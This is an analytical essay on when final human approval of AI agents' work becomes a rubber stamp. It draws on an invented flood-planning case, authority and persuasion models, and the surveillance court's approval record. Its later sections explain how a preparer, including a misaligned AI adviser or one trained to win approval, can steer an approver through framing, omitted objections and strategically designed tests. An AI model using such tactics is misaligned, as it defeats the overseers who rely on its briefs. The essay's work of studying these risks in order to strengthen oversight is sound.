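# Final human approval as a rubber stamp: when sign-off comes too late to be meaningful oversight

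## How a decision reaches the person who signs it

Final approval is the last step before a decision takes effect, when a person, called the approver, can accept or refuse what others have proposed. For example, a minister signs a regulation that civil servants drafted, or a bank officer releases a loan that a scoring model recommended. The preparer, who does the work before that step, may be a staff, a contractor, an AI system or a group of AI agents (programs that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps).

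An approver can have full power to refuse a proposal and still have no effect on the outcome. By the time the proposal arrives, other people have chosen the question, ruled out most of the possible answers and perhaps spent part of the money. A formally valid approval is a rubber stamp if the outcome would have been the same without an approver. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, and different people can hold them.

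In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) summarizes her argument that automation changes the human role without removing it, and often makes the remaining work harder because people get less practice at it. People debating autonomous weapons have long used the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop", and civilian lawmakers now rely on the same idea. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty US government policies that require human oversight of, or involvement in, algorithmic decisions.

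### An invented example

The following case is invented. A city on a river wants to reduce its flood risk, and its water department gives the job to nine AI agents. The agents examine twelve measures, including a higher river wall, a storage basin upstream, a new pumping station, a restored wetland, wider drains and the purchase of the lowest-lying homes. Over five weeks they narrow these to a shortlist of three (the wall, the basin and the pumping station), recommend the wall, and write a two-page brief. A senior official reads the brief and signs it on Friday. On Monday the city invites construction firms to bid for the work.

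The official may refuse, in which case no tender opens and, by default, the old wall stays as it is. She is competent and conscientious, and no one is trying to deceive her.

### What "human in the loop" means

Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as any individual who takes part in one particular decision that also involves an algorithm. They keep the definition narrow on purpose, because lawmakers tend to look only at the person involved in a single decision. They don't require the person to be effective, because they found in their survey of existing law that legislators regularly put people in automated processes without making sure they could do what the law expected of them. Under this definition, the official is in the loop even if she signs without reading.

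Engineers usually make finer distinctions. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a study of how developers run coding agents, distinguishes three arrangements. A person in the loop approves every consequential action before it runs. A person on the loop watches alerts or a dashboard and steps in only for exceptions. When the person is out of the loop, the agent acts alone with occasional guidance. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) looks instead at how much the person does, from trivial monitoring, through a single action at the endpoint, such as Friday's signature, to involved interaction.

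Baum and Laux replace the spatial metaphor with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, a role Baum and Laux compare to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them, a role they compare to a switch. The official is a gate because the tender cannot open without her signature. With the same brief, she would have been a switch if the city's rules had let the tender open on Monday unless she objected. Baum and Laux add that someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judging it, is in the loop but is not an overseer.

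The result of this test depends on which decision is being examined, so a claim that a process has a human in the loop is incomplete unless it names the decision. Crootof and colleagues use a lift as an example. If the task is to move the cabin to a requested floor, no human is in the loop any more, because lift operators are gone. If the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger does most of the deciding. In the flood case, the official is a gate for the decision to open the tender. She was neither gate nor switch for the decision to drop nine of the twelve measures, because the agents made that cut weeks earlier, needed nobody's consent for it, and told her only the result.

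### What people want from a final approval

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why a regulator might involve a person in an algorithmic decision. A few have little to do with the quality of the result, such as slowing a process that runs too fast or preserving someone's job. The three that matter most for sign-off are catching errors, applying human values and making someone answerable.

The professors' main example of error-catching is MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to find benefit fraud. With no person involved, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, charged them with fraud and, if they did not answer, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found an error rate of 93 percent. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44 percent of the fraud findings were wrong. The difference is some evidence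 that a reviewer can remove a large share of a system's mistakes, but this was not an experiment, and the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest. An error rate of 44 percent is also still unacceptably high. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every finding of fraud.

Calculation cannot settle questions of value. A flood model can estimate how many buildings each measure would protect, but whether the city should pay more to protect a poor district than a business quarter depends on its priorities. A person's values can also make a system's estimate wrong. Crootof and colleagues describe a system that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is wrong for a patient whose religion forbids transfusions, and a physician who knows the patient can correct it. Some scholars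 go further and hold that people deserve a human decision-maker in any matter that seriously affects them, however accurate the machine is.

The third purpose is to have someone who must explain the decision and bear its consequences. If the wall fails, residents can ask the official why she chose it. Crootof and colleagues think it may be legitimate to hold the person in the loop responsible if they had the power, information, judgment and time to make the decision. They also warn that an approver who does not understand the basis of a recommendation can do little more than justify the decision after the fact.

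A signature always shows who approved a decision. The approver can catch errors only if they have some way of seeing them, and can apply values only if the options on the page differ in ways that matter to those values. An organisation can therefore have an approval step that reliably records who was responsible and does nothing else.

### The stages before sign-off

Planners of public works have long divided preparation into steps. *The RAPID Feasibility Study Decision Framework* (2026) lists the six used by the US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE), which plans flood defences across the country: identify problems and opportunities, take stock of conditions and forecast them, formulate alternative plans, evaluate them, compare them and select one. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed eight of the Corps's flood studies and found that all followed this process. The National Academies,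 which advise the US government on science, observed that the Corps need not take the steps in order. A slightly different division, into seven stages, helps show where influence over an approver arises. The stages are setting the question, gathering evidence, generating options, cutting them, reconciling views, recommending, and committing resources.

The invented city's council asked for less flood risk. To turn that request into an instruction, the water department told the agents to find the measure that prevents the most property damage for each million spent. Under that instruction, a street of expensive houses counts for more than a street of cheap ones. Real studies also require a choice about what to measure. In the eight that GAO reviewed, the Corps used economic analysis to weigh benefits such as avoided flood damage against costs such as construction, and used separate analyses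 for wildlife habitat and for the health and safety of communities. Somebody later has to judge how much weight to give whatever the economic analysis leaves out.

Next the agents gather rainfall records, ground surveys and property values as evidence. They do not look for the number of residents who could not leave their homes in the last flood, because the instruction gives them no reason to. Some designs have a person choose the evidence. In *A-SAW* (2026), a workflow in which an agent drafts software architecture documents, a practitioner places files in a folder before drafting begins, and the agent can read only those files.

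The agents next generate twelve measures. Any measure they don't think of is left out without anyone deciding to reject it. One agent scores the twelve against the department's instruction and keeps the best three. It drops the purchase of the lowest-lying homes because that measure costs a great deal for each building it spares. The brief's only mention of this cut is the sentence "Twelve measures were assessed."

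The agents disagree about the three remaining options. One doubts that the ground under the eastern stretch can carry a higher wall. Another calculates that the wall would send more water to the next town downstream. A coordinating agent weighs these objections against the other seven assessments and chooses the wall. Both objections stay in the working logs, but neither appears in the brief. A hidden disagreement is a difference of judgement that arose among the preparers during the work but is missing from what the approver receives.

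The recommendation is the stage the official sees. The brief puts the wall first, compares it with the basin and the pumping station in a short table, and ends with a line for her signature. A blog post from the University of Kent, *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, describes the same arrangement for a single message. An AI system reads a student's request for support, assigns it a category and priority, drafts a reply and picks a service to handle it. A staff member then sees a summary and chooses whether to approve, edit or refer. By then the system has already interpreted the student's situation and presented one response as normal, even though a workflow diagram would show this step as a human decision.

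Finally, the city begins committing resources before anyone signs. While the agents work, it pays for a ground survey along the line of the wall, names the wall in an application for a national grant, and schedules the tender notice for Monday. None of these steps needs the official's signature, and each makes the plan harder to refuse.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that what a decision-support system shows its user often rests on a series of intermediate decisions the system has already made. An organisation may believe it has not automated a decision because a person takes the last step, even though that person is choosing a course of action the system suggested. The EDPS accepts that such systems are useful because of these intermediate steps. The nine agents are worth having because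 the official does not need to study twelve measures herself, and it would be odd to ask her to repeat five weeks of work on a Friday afternoon.

### Why the placement of approval matters now

Asking a person for approval is already one of the most common ways to control an AI agent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent security measures, found mechanisms that pause the agent for a human decision in fifteen production systems, four plugins and five academic papers. In industry, the only other kind of control as widespread was limits that users set beforehand on what the agent may access.

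AI agents now carry out long chains of work, which makes human approval difficult. More than a hundred contributors from thirteen countries, including AI companies, government institutes and universities, took part in the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. Its companion report on agents includes human oversight among its ten principles. The contributors hold that as chains of action grow longer and more complex, "it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action". They call for structured human decisions at defined points, which organisations should choose according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. They treat approval before an action as one of several tools, alongside live monitoring, batch review and oversight assisted by other AI systems. In their view, people can relax the approval requirement as agents prove reliable.

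*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* reports a practice close to this advice. Human approval appeared in 36 percent of the agent loops in its collection, mostly for actions that were destructive, touched a live system, involved money or reached outside the organisation. The paper recommends placing the checkpoint at irreversible steps rather than routine ones, because users too readily trust plans that merely look plausible.

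By that rule the city has done well, because a person must approve the tender, which is costly, public and hard to take back. The rule would not require approval for the cut from twelve measures to three, since no money moved, no outside system changed, and an agent could have restored the nine lost measures in seconds. Yet that cut did more than the signature to determine what the city will build. Rules that require approval according to the danger of each action can miss the steps that settle a decision, because those steps are often harmless in themselves and easy to reverse when they occur.

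A-SAW ends in sign-off by two people in named roles, which its designers treat as the last barrier. Other designs bring the person in earlier. Devin, a commercial coding agent, asks its user to approve a plan first and the finished code later, according to the survey of agent security. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) describes a system for engineers that pauses at four points. It first pauses while the problem is being defined, if the user's description is incomplete or ambiguous, and it lets the user settle the analysis strategy before any agent writes code. These pauses let the user influence stages that a late sign-off cannot, though a person can approve a problem definition with as little scrutiny as a brief.

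In the city's case, giving the official more time to read on Friday would not bring back the nine measures or the two objections in the logs. Her signature still has some value, because she can stop a bad project, and the chance that she would refuse may have kept worse ones out of the brief. What must be true before Friday for her signature to count as oversight?

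## What makes an approval real

An approval is real when any good reason to refuse would probably reach the approver and change the outcome. The approver therefore needs relevant evidence, alternatives that are still available, enough time and competence to compare them, and the power to refuse without consequences she can't bear. The proposal must also reach her while refusal still matters. Any one of these five conditions can fail while the others hold, as some variations on the city's flood plan show.

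Suppose first that the official has a free week, an engineer to advise her, three options the city could really build and a mayor who will back whatever she decides. The city has not yet spent any money. But the brief omits one agent's doubt about the ground under the eastern stretch. She reasons well but still approves a wall that may sink, because she lacks the evidence she needs, and more pages on rainfall would not supply it.

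In a second version of the case, the brief includes the doubt about the ground, but the basin and the pumping station are no longer live alternatives. An alternative is live only if someone could carry it out and a reasonable person might prefer it. The basin needs land that the city sold last year, and the pumping station needs more electricity than the local grid can supply. She can choose only between a new wall on doubtful ground and the default, an old wall that will probably fail in the next large flood.

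In a third version, she gets all the evidence and options, but in 400 pages of soil data that arrive an hour before she has to sign. Even a week would not help if she could not read a soil report and had nobody to ask.

She may also understand everything and prefer the basin, but sign for the wall because the mayor dismissed the last official who refused. The law gives her the power to refuse, but few people would use it if they expected to lose their job. Some personal risk in refusing is tolerable, and even useful if it discourages frivolous refusals.

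Finally, suppose that she would refuse and the mayor would support her, but the city signed the construction contract on Wednesday and will build the wall whatever she writes on Friday.

### Three accounts of oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reach a similar list by assuming that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They define a person's oversight of a system as effective if and only if the person has causal power (they can make a relevant difference), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation), self-control (they can decide on an action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (they want to do the job properly). Effectiveness is a matter of degree in their account, so an overseer needs enough of each for the context. They leave out competence, which is roughly knowing what to do and being able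 to do it, because the other conditions already cover it. The list above includes competence because an organisation chooses who signs and can choose someone competent.

The two lists differ over how bad the consequences of refusing can be. Sterz and colleagues exclude pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work, but they count an unattractive option as a real one, such as halting a whole production line for fun. Read literally, this gives causal power to an official who would lose her job for refusing. The requirement that the consequences be bearable is stricter for a practical reason. If nobody in her post would ever accept losing the job, the people who prepare proposals can count on her signature.

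The five conditions give the official an opportunity to judge, but they don't cover her intentions. She can still sign without reading because she wants to get home early. Intentions can also conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must guard against unfairness and also invite only the best candidates, when the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), designers may be unable to stop an ill-intentioned overseer, but they can make good intentions more likely by making the work motivating and satisfying.

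An older account considers the whole process and gives no special place to the person who gives final approval. It comes from the debate over "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons, a term that still has no universally accepted definition (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*). *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

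A system meets the tracking condition if it responds correctly to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts in the world, including when those reasons or facts change. The paper's example is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. Its answers were good, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. The flood agents have a similar fault. If twice as many people were unable to leave their homes in a flood, the agents would still recommend the same wall, because they are instructed to count only property damage.

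Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them meets the condition, because the same person must have both kinds of understanding. A city can have the same problem if its engineers know how the agents chose the wall and only the official expects to answer for it.

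On this account, a human decision at the last moment is not enough for control, because a person can make it by reflex. It is also not always necessary. A commander who understands a weapon and sends it only where it will behave as intended may control it without approving each attack, though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that current training and institutions make this possible. They also expect people to check a system before relying on it. If a pilot could have found out that the aircraft would block an emergency manoeuvre but did not check, he is responsible for the resulting crash. For the official, checking the system would mean asking in the first week how the agents will cut the list.

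The most recent of the three is the 9A Framework, which Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) propose in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* for research that people and AI agents carry out together. It separates who performs an activity from who may turn the result into a consequential decision. They consider human approval substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and genuinely override or escalate the recommendation. Otherwise it risks "becoming ceremonial". The official's approval fails this standard because both objections stayed in the logs. The right to request checks also matters because an approver who can only say yes or no cannot obtain what the brief leaves out.

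Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is conceptual and that nobody has tested its proposed relationships in real scientific settings. The other two accounts also rest on argument and examples. They help in judging whether a particular approval is meaningful, but they don't estimate how often approvals are a formality.

### Who decides when the preparer knows more

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of the problem. An approver has the right to decide, and a preparer looks for a project to propose. At first all the projects look alike to both, and some are so bad that picking one blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The preparer investigates and learns what every project is worth with probability e; otherwise it learns nothing. The approver investigates separately and learns everything with probability E.

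If the approver succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the preparer recommends. If only the preparer succeeds, it proposes its own favourite, and she accepts because that project is worth something to her on average and she cannot identify a better one. If both fail, no project goes ahead. The preparer therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e.

If, for illustration, E = 0.1 and e = 0.9, the preparer effectively makes (1 − 0.1) × 0.9 = 81 percent of the decisions and the approver makes 10 percent. In the remaining 9 percent, neither knows enough to decide and nothing happens. The approver signs every project that goes ahead, but the preparer has chosen 89 percent of them.

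In the model, E is the probability that the approver is informed, meaning that she knows the worth of every project, including those the preparer did not propose. For the flood plan, E is the chance that the official knows enough to choose among all twelve measures. Reading her two-page brief on three of them barely raises that chance.

An approver in this model has good reason to accept proposals she does not understand, and to investigate less as the preparer improves. Let B be the value to her of her favourite project, and let α be the fraction of B that she gets, on average, from the preparer's favourite. She gains (1 − αe)B by becoming informed, and she investigates until further effort is no longer worthwhile. With α = 0.6 and e = 0.9, the gain is 46 percent of B. With a more capable and better aligned preparer (α = 0.9 and e = 0.95), it falls to 14.5 percent. She can then sensibly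 read less, which increases the preparer's real authority.

An approver who supervises many preparers has less attention for each, and one with a short deadline makes only a cursory check. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors and outside thesis examiners who get involved only once the document is finished usually have to accept it. They also raise the possibility that a preparer who prefers an option that would not suit the approver might submit it late on purpose, though lateness could then make the approver suspicious.

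The same model also supports light supervision. A preparer who expects the approver to overrule it gains less from finding a good project, and so searches less hard. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best to overload its managers somewhat, since a busy manager can credibly promise not to interfere. That argument is weaker for an AI agent that runs the same search whether or not anyone might overrule it.

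### What an approval is worth

The share of decisions that an approver controls does not show how much good she does. A more direct measure is:

value of an approval = expected result with the approver − expected result without the approver

The result here is what the approved projects achieve, minus drawbacks such as delay and the time the approver spends. It doesn't include the separate benefit of having someone who must answer for the decision.

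In the model above, suppose the approver's favourite project is worth 100 to her and α is 0.6. The expected result with her approval is 0.1 × 100 + 0.81 × 60 = 58.6. If her approval weren't required, the preparer's choice would go ahead whenever the preparer was informed, and the expected result would be 0.9 × 60 = 54. The approval is therefore worth 4.6, before subtracting the effort of her investigation. But if the preparer would search harder without her, and succeed 98 percent of the time instead of 90, the result without her would be 58.8, and requiring her approval would lower the expected result by 0.2.

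A rubber stamp takes time and changes no outcomes, so at best it has no value. An approver who changes many outcomes can also have no value if she blocks as much good as harm.

An approval gets its value from the approver's own judgement of the proposals she sees and from the threat of refusal, which leads preparers to repair or drop weak proposals before she sees them. To separate the two, imagine a Friday on which she secretly signs everything unread while all the preparers still believe that she reads. The proposals are as good as usual, so any value the approval has that day comes from the threat. Any additional value it has on an ordinary Friday comes from her judgement. If the preparers find out that she isn't reading, the threat disappears too.

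The threat of rejection can work even when the approver knows very little. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole change their model so that one of the plausible projects would harm the approver, and the preparer has evidence she can verify. She can then refuse any proposal until the preparer proves that it is not the harmful one. The official could likewise reject any flood plan that arrives without an independent ground survey. This works only if she can check the proof, and it still leaves the choice among the safe plans to the preparer. Threats can also do damage when preparers drop good plans because they expect her to dislike them.

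### Two offices with the same approval rate

Two hypothetical offices each receive 100 proposals a year. If preparers expected no scrutiny, 20 of the proposals in each office would be harmful, and each harmful one would cost the public 5 million. In the first office, the preparers know that the approver reads closely, so they repair 19 of the 20 before submitting them, and she refuses the last. In the second office, nobody reads the proposals. All 20 harmful ones take effect, and the office refuses one sound proposal because its form lacks a date.

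Both offices approve 99 percent of submissions. The first approver prevents 100 million in harm, 95 million through the threat and 5 million through her judgement, while the second prevents none. The approval rate doesn't reflect this difference because it covers only what preparers submit, and nearly all of the first approver's effect comes before submission. If her preparers were careful enough to repair the twentieth proposal too, her rate would rise to 100 percent. Aghion and Tirole similarly warn that anyone who measures real authority by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates needs to correct for the projects that subordinates never propose because they expect to be overruled.

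To tell the offices apart, an investigator would have to examine what changed before submission and why, or plant known errors among real cases to see whether the reviewer catches them.

### The surveillance court

Many critics took the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's high approval rate as proof that it was a rubber stamp. Congress established the court in 1978 to rule on federal agencies' requests for intelligence warrants, and its judges normally hear only the government's side. From 1979 to 2012, agencies submitted 33,900 requests and the judges denied eleven, an approval rate of 99.97 percent.

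Clarke argues in the 2014 law review essay *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* that the court's high approval rate is not by itself evidence of neglect. Applications take time and put reputations at risk, and after tens of thousands of applications, government lawyers know what the judges will accept. The judges also commonly indicate how they plan to rule before an application is final. Agencies therefore have little reason to submit requests the court would reject.

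If this explanation is right, other one-sided proceedings should have similar approval rates, and Clarke finds that they do. Courts approved 99.93 percent of 50,419 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 1968 and 2012. In the year to September 2008, they approved 760 of 763 requests for delayed-notice search warrants. The comparison is evidence against the idea that the intelligence court is unusually lenient, but it does not rule out that all of these proceedings are rubber stamps, an objection Clarke calls credible. Ordinary wiretaps also have a later safeguard, since a defendant can usually challenge the evidence at trial.

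The court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton (2013), told senators in *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* and an earlier letter enclosed with it that the published approval rate covers only final applications. The government normally submits a draft at least seven days ahead. A court lawyer analyzes its weaknesses, the assigned judge forms a preliminary view, and staff pass that view to the government, which can then add information, amend the application, ask for a hearing, submit it unchanged or drop it. From July to September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes to the information provided or the powers granted in 24.4 percent of matters.

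That figure is good evidence that somebody reads the applications, but weaker evidence about how much the reading matters. Walton cautioned that whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone caused it, can be a judgement call, and he gave no count of the drafts that agencies withdrew. Clarke adds that even if every altered request would otherwise have failed, more than three-quarters went through unaltered. Those requests may have been sound from the start, or the court may have missed their faults.

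The same correspondence also supports a less flattering reading. KBIA (2013), a public radio station in Missouri, noted that court staff may meet government lawyers two or three times a week, so critics could accuse the court of working "hand in glove" with them. The court would meet applicants often whether it was using early feedback to enforce a strict standard or helping them get their requests through. Comparing the drafts with the final applications would help settle which it is, if outsiders could see them. Because the hearings are one-sided, even a judge who reads every page relies on the lawyers who want the warrant for most of the facts. Clarke thinks the one-sided hearings and the court's secrecy deserve more concern than its approval rate.

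## How framing and selected evidence steer the approver

An approver who reads every page still depends on whoever decided what the pages would contain. People use the word "framing" for three kinds of influence: choosing the problem and the measure of success, choosing which facts to show, and choosing the words. An approver who suspects slanted wording can rewrite a sentence and see whether her opinion changes, but she can't recover a missing fact that way. If the brief addresses the wrong problem, it can be accurate, complete and neutrally worded and still lead her to approve something she wouldn't have wanted.

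### Choosing the problem

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) drew on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team to describe how a vague goal becomes a prediction problem. The team has to choose one outcome for the model to predict. Often nobody has measured the outcome they care about, so they substitute something measurable, called a proxy. An employer may want "good" sales staff, meaning personable people, but rank applicants by predicted sales because sales figures are easier to monitor than personality. A manager who approves the top ten may think she is choosing good employees, although someone else has already defined "good" as high predicted sales.

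According to Passi and Barocas, teams keep negotiating these definitions as a project goes on, rarely with ethical questions explicitly in mind. The available data and methods influence the final question as much as the original goal does.

The choice of measure alone can decide the flood case. Suppose each million spent on the wall prevents 3 million in property damage, and each million spent on the upstream basin prevents 2.5 million. But the basin would protect 400 residents who can't leave their homes in a flood, while the wall would protect 40. The department compares the two only by property damage, so the official sees correct numbers that favor the wall and nothing about these residents.

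A bad measure is also hard to detect later, because organisations tend to evaluate the work with the same measure. Passi and Barocas give the example of police forces that use arrests as a proxy for crime, although arrests are a racially biased record of it. If developers also test their model against arrest records, it can score well while reproducing the bias, and they have no way to see its mistakes. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that the flood agents found the option that prevents the most damage per million, but would learn nothing about the residents.

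*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that AI systems often exercise authority before anyone makes a final decision by helping to define what the decision is about, for example by treating need as a predicted cost or merit as a score. The people involved then seem to make a meaningful choice, but on terms they had no part in setting. Ji argues that this can happen even when they have plenty of options. The argument is philosophical and mostly concerns people whose own lives the decision affects, such as a student choosing a career, but it also applies to the official. If she received all twelve flood measures ranked by property damage, she would have more options but would still be choosing on terms she didn't set.

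### Choosing the words

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One group read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72 percent chose A. A second group read that 400 people would die under A, while B had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78 percent chose B. The programmes were identical in both versions, but 72 percent of the first group chose the certain option, compared with 22 percent of the second.

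Wording can also affect what people do with their own money. In a field experiment with the savings app Acorns, about 30 percent of new users signed up for a recurring deposit when the app presented it as $5 a day, compared with about 7 percent when it presented the same amount as $150 a month.

AI preparers may also be sensitive to wording, so how the water department phrases its instruction could affect what its agents recommend. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on a choice between a safe option and a gamble, worded as either lives saved or lives lost. The models could open some of seven cards with further information. Even with the cards, their choices under the two wordings stayed within ten percentage points of each other in only 6 of 18 comparisons, and two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points. Earlier work found reasoning models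 largely insensitive to this kind of wording, so a city can't assume either result for the model it uses.

Slanted wording is the easiest of these problems to fix. The city could require every brief to state each outcome both ways, for example "keeps 900 of 1,000 homes dry and lets 100 flood", so that the official at least sees the losses as well as the gains.

### Choosing the facts

Nobody can read everything, so somebody has to leave facts out. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) model an algorithm that picks a few facts about a case for a person to consider, and they distinguish two ways of reading its selection. Suppose the flood brief includes a ground survey for only the western stretch of the wall. A naive reader takes the survey at face value and assumes the eastern ground is about average. A sophisticated reader also considers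 why the eastern survey is missing, and becomes more doubtful about the ground there. Guo and Spiess think real people probably do some of both. But the sophisticated reader in their model knows the rule the algorithm uses to pick facts, while the official doesn't know how her nine agents choose theirs.

Guo and Spiess's results also support selecting which facts to show, since extra information can mislead more than it helps. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, a decision-maker who received ten facts chosen for each home did better than one who received all 43 facts other than the price. But this result assumes that the algorithm's designer and the decision-maker want the same thing. They acknowledge that a designer with other aims could deceive the decision-maker by leaving out the most relevant facts, even if every fact shown were true.

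### A briefing designed to persuade

A preparer can steer even a perfectly rational approver who knows exactly how the preparer produced the evidence. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed this in 2011 with a model called Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender decides what information to generate and a receiver updates her beliefs correctly and then acts.

Suppose a proposed flood measure has a 30 percent chance of working. The official considers a bad approval and a mistaken refusal equally harmful, so she approves if the chance of success is at least 50 percent. The preparer is trying to get approval whether or not the measure works. If it gives her no information, she will refuse, because 30 percent is too low. If it gives her the result of a perfect test, she will approve only if the measure works, so the chance of approval is 30 percent.

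The preparer can do better with a worse test. It designs one that always passes a measure that works and also passes 3 out of 7 that don't. Out of 100 measures, the results are:

| | Passes, so she approves | Does not pass, so she refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would work | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Would not work | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Half of the measures that pass will work, which is just enough for her to approve them. If the test passed any more of the bad ones, fewer than half of the passing measures would work, and she would refuse everything. The preparer therefore gets 60 approvals, twice as many as with a perfect test.

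The official decides correctly in 70 cases, approving 30 good measures and refusing 40 bad ones. Without an approver, the preparer would adopt every measure and be right in 30 cases, so her veto raises accuracy by 40 percentage points. But she would also have been right in 70 cases if she had refused everything without reading, so the briefing adds nothing. An outsider would be unlikely to guess this from her record, because an official who refuses 40 percent of proposals looks demanding.

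In the model, the preparer commits to its test in advance and reports the result whatever it is. If it could run the test privately and report a pass every time, a rational official would learn to ignore the report. She would refuse everything and be right 70 percent of the time, but the preparer would get no approvals. An automated procedure may come fairly close to real commitment if the city can inspect the code and see every run. An AI system trained to win approval could also arrive at such a test without anyone intending it.

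The other assumption is that the official is rational. If she believed every pass, the preparer could pass everything. She would then approve all 100 measures and be right on 30 of them, the same result as having no approver.

She can do better if she announces a stricter standard beforehand and keeps to it. Suppose she refuses anything with less than a 75 percent chance of working. The preparer's best test then passes only 1 in 7 of the bad measures, so 30 good and 10 bad ones reach her with a pass, and she is right 90 percent of the time. The rule is hard to keep when a proposal arrives with a 60 percent chance of success, because she would be better off approving it. The rule can also backfire if no available test is accurate enough to meet it.

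### How much a misaligned adviser can help

In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) apply the same kind of model to an AI system that advises a person on several yes-or-no questions at once. The person scores a point for each correct answer, while the system's objective is to get her to answer yes as often as possible. Yachbes and Tardos prove that when the system gives the advice that best serves its objective, her score is at most 1.5 times what it would be without advice.

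The upper bound of 3/2 follows from a more informative result, that such advice can close at most half of the gap between her unaided score and a perfect one. With ten flood measures that each have a 30 percent chance of working, she gets 7 right on average by refusing them all, so advice could raise her average to at most 8.5. If the measures succeed or fail independently, she gains nothing. She can gain when the questions are linked, and Yachbes and Tardos construct a case with six linked questions in which her score rises by a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26.

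In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023), the preparer chooses the proposal as well as the evidence. To apply the model to the flood case, we can place the possible policies on a line, with the old wall at 0 and the largest new wall, which the preparer wants, at 1. Negative numbers mean taking down part of the old wall so that the river can spread. Neither side knows which point would be best for the official, but the preparer can design a study that reveals something about it. The official's loss grows with the square of the distance from her best point, so she accepts any proposal up to twice the point she expects to be best. Anything beyond that is worse for her, on average, than keeping the old wall.

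Suppose her best point is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Its average is 0, so without a study she accepts no new wall. If the preparer's losses also grow with the square of the distance, the study that serves it best reports only whether her best point is above −1/3. The point is above −1/3 two times out of three. It then averages 1/3, and she accepts a wall of size 2/3. On average that wall leaves her exactly as well off as the old one, because the preparer has asked for as much as she will accept.

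If both sides know that the official wants at least some new wall, the preparer does best to tell her nothing. The preparer benefits most from persuasion when their aims are far apart, so an informative brief is no sign that it shares hers. Kim and colleagues call the preparer's commitment to the study crucial, as it is in the simpler model. They also find that their simple rule for what she accepts no longer holds if her losses don't grow with the square of the distance.

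### Experiments on AI-written summaries

These models show what a determined preparer could achieve. Experiments, mostly with shoppers, have begun to measure how much ordinary AI-written summaries change readers' decisions.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego recruited 70 people to read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. The university's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 84 percent of summary readers said they would buy the product, compared with 52 percent of those who read the originals. The gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62 percent, though the university describes it as "32% more likely".

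The researchers chose examples in which the summary had changed the tone drastically, for instance from negative to positive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a reversal in tone affects readers, but the figure does not estimate the effect of a typical summary. The full paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), reports that 26.42 percent of summaries changed the tone at all. An earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks down the changes for four models. Only 1.4 to 2.2 percent of the summaries of Amazon reviews turned a negative text into a positive one, and the most common change was from positive to neutral.

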